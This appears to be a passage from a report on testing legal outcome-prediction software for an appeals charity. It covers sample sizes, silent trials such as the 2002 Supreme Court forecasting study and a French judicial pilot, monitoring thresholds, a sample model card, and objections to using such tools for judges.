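With 1,000 test cases, an accuracy of 85% has a margin of error of 2.2 points. Recall is measured only on the appeals that succeeded, so its margin is wider. If 220 of the 1,000 appeals succeeded and the classifier finds 40% of them, the margin is 6.5 points, and true recall could be anywhere from about 34% to 46%.

A group that makes up 5% of clients would have 50 test cases and about 11 successful appeals. If the software found four of the 11, the Wilson interval for its recall would run from 15% to 65%. The charity could not tell from this test whether the software works for that group.

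The same formula gives the number of cases to collect. To estimate a recall of about 40% to within five points, the charity needs 369 successful appeals, or nearly 1,700 appeals in all. To estimate recall for the small group to within ten points, it needs 93 successful appeals from that group. This would take about 8,500 appeals chosen at random, but only about 420 if the charity deliberately collects that group's cases. It would then have to weight the groups by their real shares when calculating overall scores.

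Testers should use the number of cases, rather than the number of documents, as the sample size when they calculate the margin of error. Lera and colleagues tested on 143,444 documents from 20,545 cases, about seven per case. The documents in a case share an outcome, so treating them as independent could make the margin of error up to 2.6 times too small.

Lera and colleagues also show why errors should be reported by outcome. Their model was 61% accurate overall, but it identified 84% of the documents from settled cases and only 40% of those from cases the plaintiff won. A plaintiff who knew only the overall accuracy would not expect the model to miss most documents from winning cases.

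If a tester compares 40 combinations of year, region and group at the 5% significance level, about two will look unusual by chance even if the classifier works equally well on all of them. The charity should choose which comparisons matter before seeing the results, and publish the number of cases behind each one.

### Silent trials on pending cases

In a silent trial, the developer stores forecasts for pending cases, as Medvedeva and McBride recommend. Nobody who advises on or decides those cases sees the forecasts until the court has ruled.

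The classic example is *Competing Approaches to Predicting Supreme Court Decision Making* (Martin, Quinn and colleagues, 2004), which forecast the outcomes of cases that the US Supreme Court heard in its 2002 term. Its statistical model, trained on 628 earlier decisions, used six facts about each case, such as the type of petitioner and which appeals court the case came from. The researchers also recruited 83 experts, 38 of whom had clerked for a Supreme Court justice. The experts could read anything, including the parties' briefs. The researchers posted all the forecasts on a website before oral argument.

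The model was right in 51 of 68 cases (75%), while the experts were right in 59% of their 171 forecasts. These experts had access to the legal materials, unlike lawyers who label a single complaint, so their result is better evidence that experience alone does not make someone a good forecaster. However, the experts did better than the model on a few technical cases about judicial power.

The model's 75% accuracy on the 68 test cases may be no better than always predicting a win for the petitioner, the side that asked the Supreme Court to hear the case. Petitioners have historically won at least 66% of the time (Feldman, 2026), and at a 66% rate this simple rule would get about 45 of the 68 cases right. The 95% Wilson interval for the model's accuracy runs from 64% to 84%, which includes 66%.

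Martin and colleagues later found a bug in their code, so the forecasts they first posted did not match the model's actual predictions. They corrected the forecasts and described the bug on the website. Anyone running a silent trial should therefore store the input documents and the exact software version along with the forecasts, so that others can check whether a correction benefited from hindsight.

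Researchers still use the Supreme Court for such tests. Good Judgment Open's *2025-26 Supreme Court "SCOTUSbot" Forecasting Challenge* (2025), run with The Economist, invited the public to compete with language models on pending cases. Stillwell and Harrington (2026), in *Predicting the Court*, tested four language models on every case argued in the same term and found that the usual metrics overstated their performance.

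The early results of a silent trial will probably overstate accuracy, because the cases that last longest also tend to be the hardest to predict. Suppose 60% of cases end within a year, and the software gets 85% of those right but only 65% of the rest. After a year its measured accuracy would be 85%, but its accuracy across all cases would be 77%. The charity should choose a fixed group of cases, such as all those from one year, and wait until nearly all have ended.

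### What courts have tried

No court seems to have published a silent trial of a text classifier. The closest published example is a French test in 2017 of whether judges found a program useful. For *Le travail des juges et les algorithmes de traitement de la jurisprudence* (2019), Licoppe and Dumoulin interviewed the project's leader and four judges who took part, about half the participants at one of the two appeal courts.

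The software, referred to as PréviCompute, estimated compensation from past appeal rulings. The judges tried it a few times and lost interest because it returned too many irrelevant results and offered too few ways to refine a search. Several of them first used it to look up their own decisions and compare them with the average.

The Sénat's *Experimentation de la justice predictive* (2022) concludes that the software needed significant improvement and, as it stood, offered nothing extra to judges who already had good research tools. In its reply to Houbron, the ministry said judges and lawyers agreed that the software did not meet their needs. None of these accounts reports a comparison between the software's estimates and later rulings, so the trial provides no evidence of its accuracy. The trial did reveal a failure at step 1 within about three months.

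A silent trial also cannot show how people will react to the forecasts. *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* reports that, in the Wisconsin experiment, showing judges a risk score appeared to widen an existing difference between their decisions about men and women. A review, *Man and machine* (2026), describes research on 62 judges in which some made better decisions than an algorithm recommended. These judges seemed better at picking out the relevant facts from the additional information they had. Following the algorithm more closely might have made their decisions worse.

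After the silent trial, the charity should therefore show caseworkers the forecasts for a random half of clients and compare the results for the two halves.

### Monitoring and stopping

Clients whom the charity turns away may never appeal, so it can monitor false hopes more easily than missed wins. Suppose, as in the cost table, that the charity advises on 1,000 appeals a year and the software flags 400, of which 154 should succeed. Every six months the charity can check the outcomes of that period's 200 flagged appeals, expecting about 77 wins. If it treats fewer than 64 wins as an alarm, it would get a false alarm in about one check in 40 while the success rate stayed at 38.5%. If the rate fell to 30%, about seven checks in ten would trigger the alarm.

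This check does not cover the 600 clients whom the software did not flag. To find missed wins, the charity could support a random tenth of these clients. It should see six or seven wins in 60 appeals, and 15 would be a clear sign that the software was missing too many. The clients would have to know that their chances looked poor and agree to go ahead.

When a new statute or leading judgment changes the rules, the charity should suspend forecasts for the affected cases the same day, without waiting for performance statistics. If the court's template or the software that converts scanned files into text changes, the charity should at least test the classifier again.

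### What to publish

Medvedeva and McBride recommend publishing the results as a model card, a short document that accompanies a model and covers its intended users and uses, benefits, harms and social effects. Stanford HAI's *Legal AI’s Legibility Problem* (2026) describes wider calls for information on how likely and how severe the errors of legal AI are. The charity's card might read:

- **Use:** caseworkers choosing which appeals to support, after the lower court has ruled.
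- **Not for:** judges, or clients without an adviser.
- **Test:** 1,000 appeals, all later than the training cases, of which 220 succeeded.
- **Errors:** finds 70% of winning appeals (64% to 76%), and wrongly flags 246 of the 780 that fail.
- **Cost ratio:** a missed win counts as four false hopes.
- **Unknown:** accuracy for any group with fewer than 93 successful appeals in the test.
- **Stop if:** fewer than 64 of 200 flagged appeals succeed, or the law changes.

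The checklist and the card help only if the developer has done the underlying tests. The checklist does not cover sample sizes, calibration or monitoring, so a developer could tick every box after testing the classifier on 40 cases.

### Objections to the procedure

Most pre-decision files are closed to researchers. Watson and colleagues note that these include the UK Employment Tribunal's claim and response forms. But a law firm, charity or court already holds the files it would need to test software for its own use, and can use them subject to confidentiality and data protection rules. The more serious problem is that outsiders can't check the result. A court could let an independent examiner run the test on its premises and publish the counts. The US Supreme Court already publishes most of the parties' filings, and the Danish Supreme Court publishes its judgments together with the lower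 courts' decisions.

Silent trials also take a long time. At 1,000 appeals a year, collecting the nearly 1,700 needed for a reliable recall figure takes 20 months, and the last rulings might come a year after that. If the software is as good as the cost table assumes and a false hope costs €2,500, each year of waiting costs €675,000, the difference between supporting everybody and using the 20% threshold.

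The charity can save most of this time by using archived files. For example, it can train the software on cases up to 2022, freeze it, and test it on documents filed from 2023 in cases that have since ended. Running it silently on incoming files for a few months would then be enough to catch problems with those files. This shortcut doesn't work for a language model whose training data cover the test years.

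The most fundamental objection is that some uses would be unjustified at any level of accuracy. Medvedeva and McBride believe that people should be responsible for judging. They oppose judges using these systems to make decisions, or even to check whether a planned decision matches the forecast. Judges who aligned their rulings with forecasts might also lose some of their skill. On this view, a verdict recommender for judges fails at step 1, whatever the results of the other eight steps.

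The objection is harder to apply to every use because French judges already use some standard tools. Licoppe and Dumoulin describe a spreadsheet that gives compensation for unfair dismissal by the worker's age and length of service, and a national reference guide for bodily injuries. But judges wrote both tools and can see how they reach a figure, and some court presidents still resisted publishing the injury guide for fear that judges would feel bound by it.
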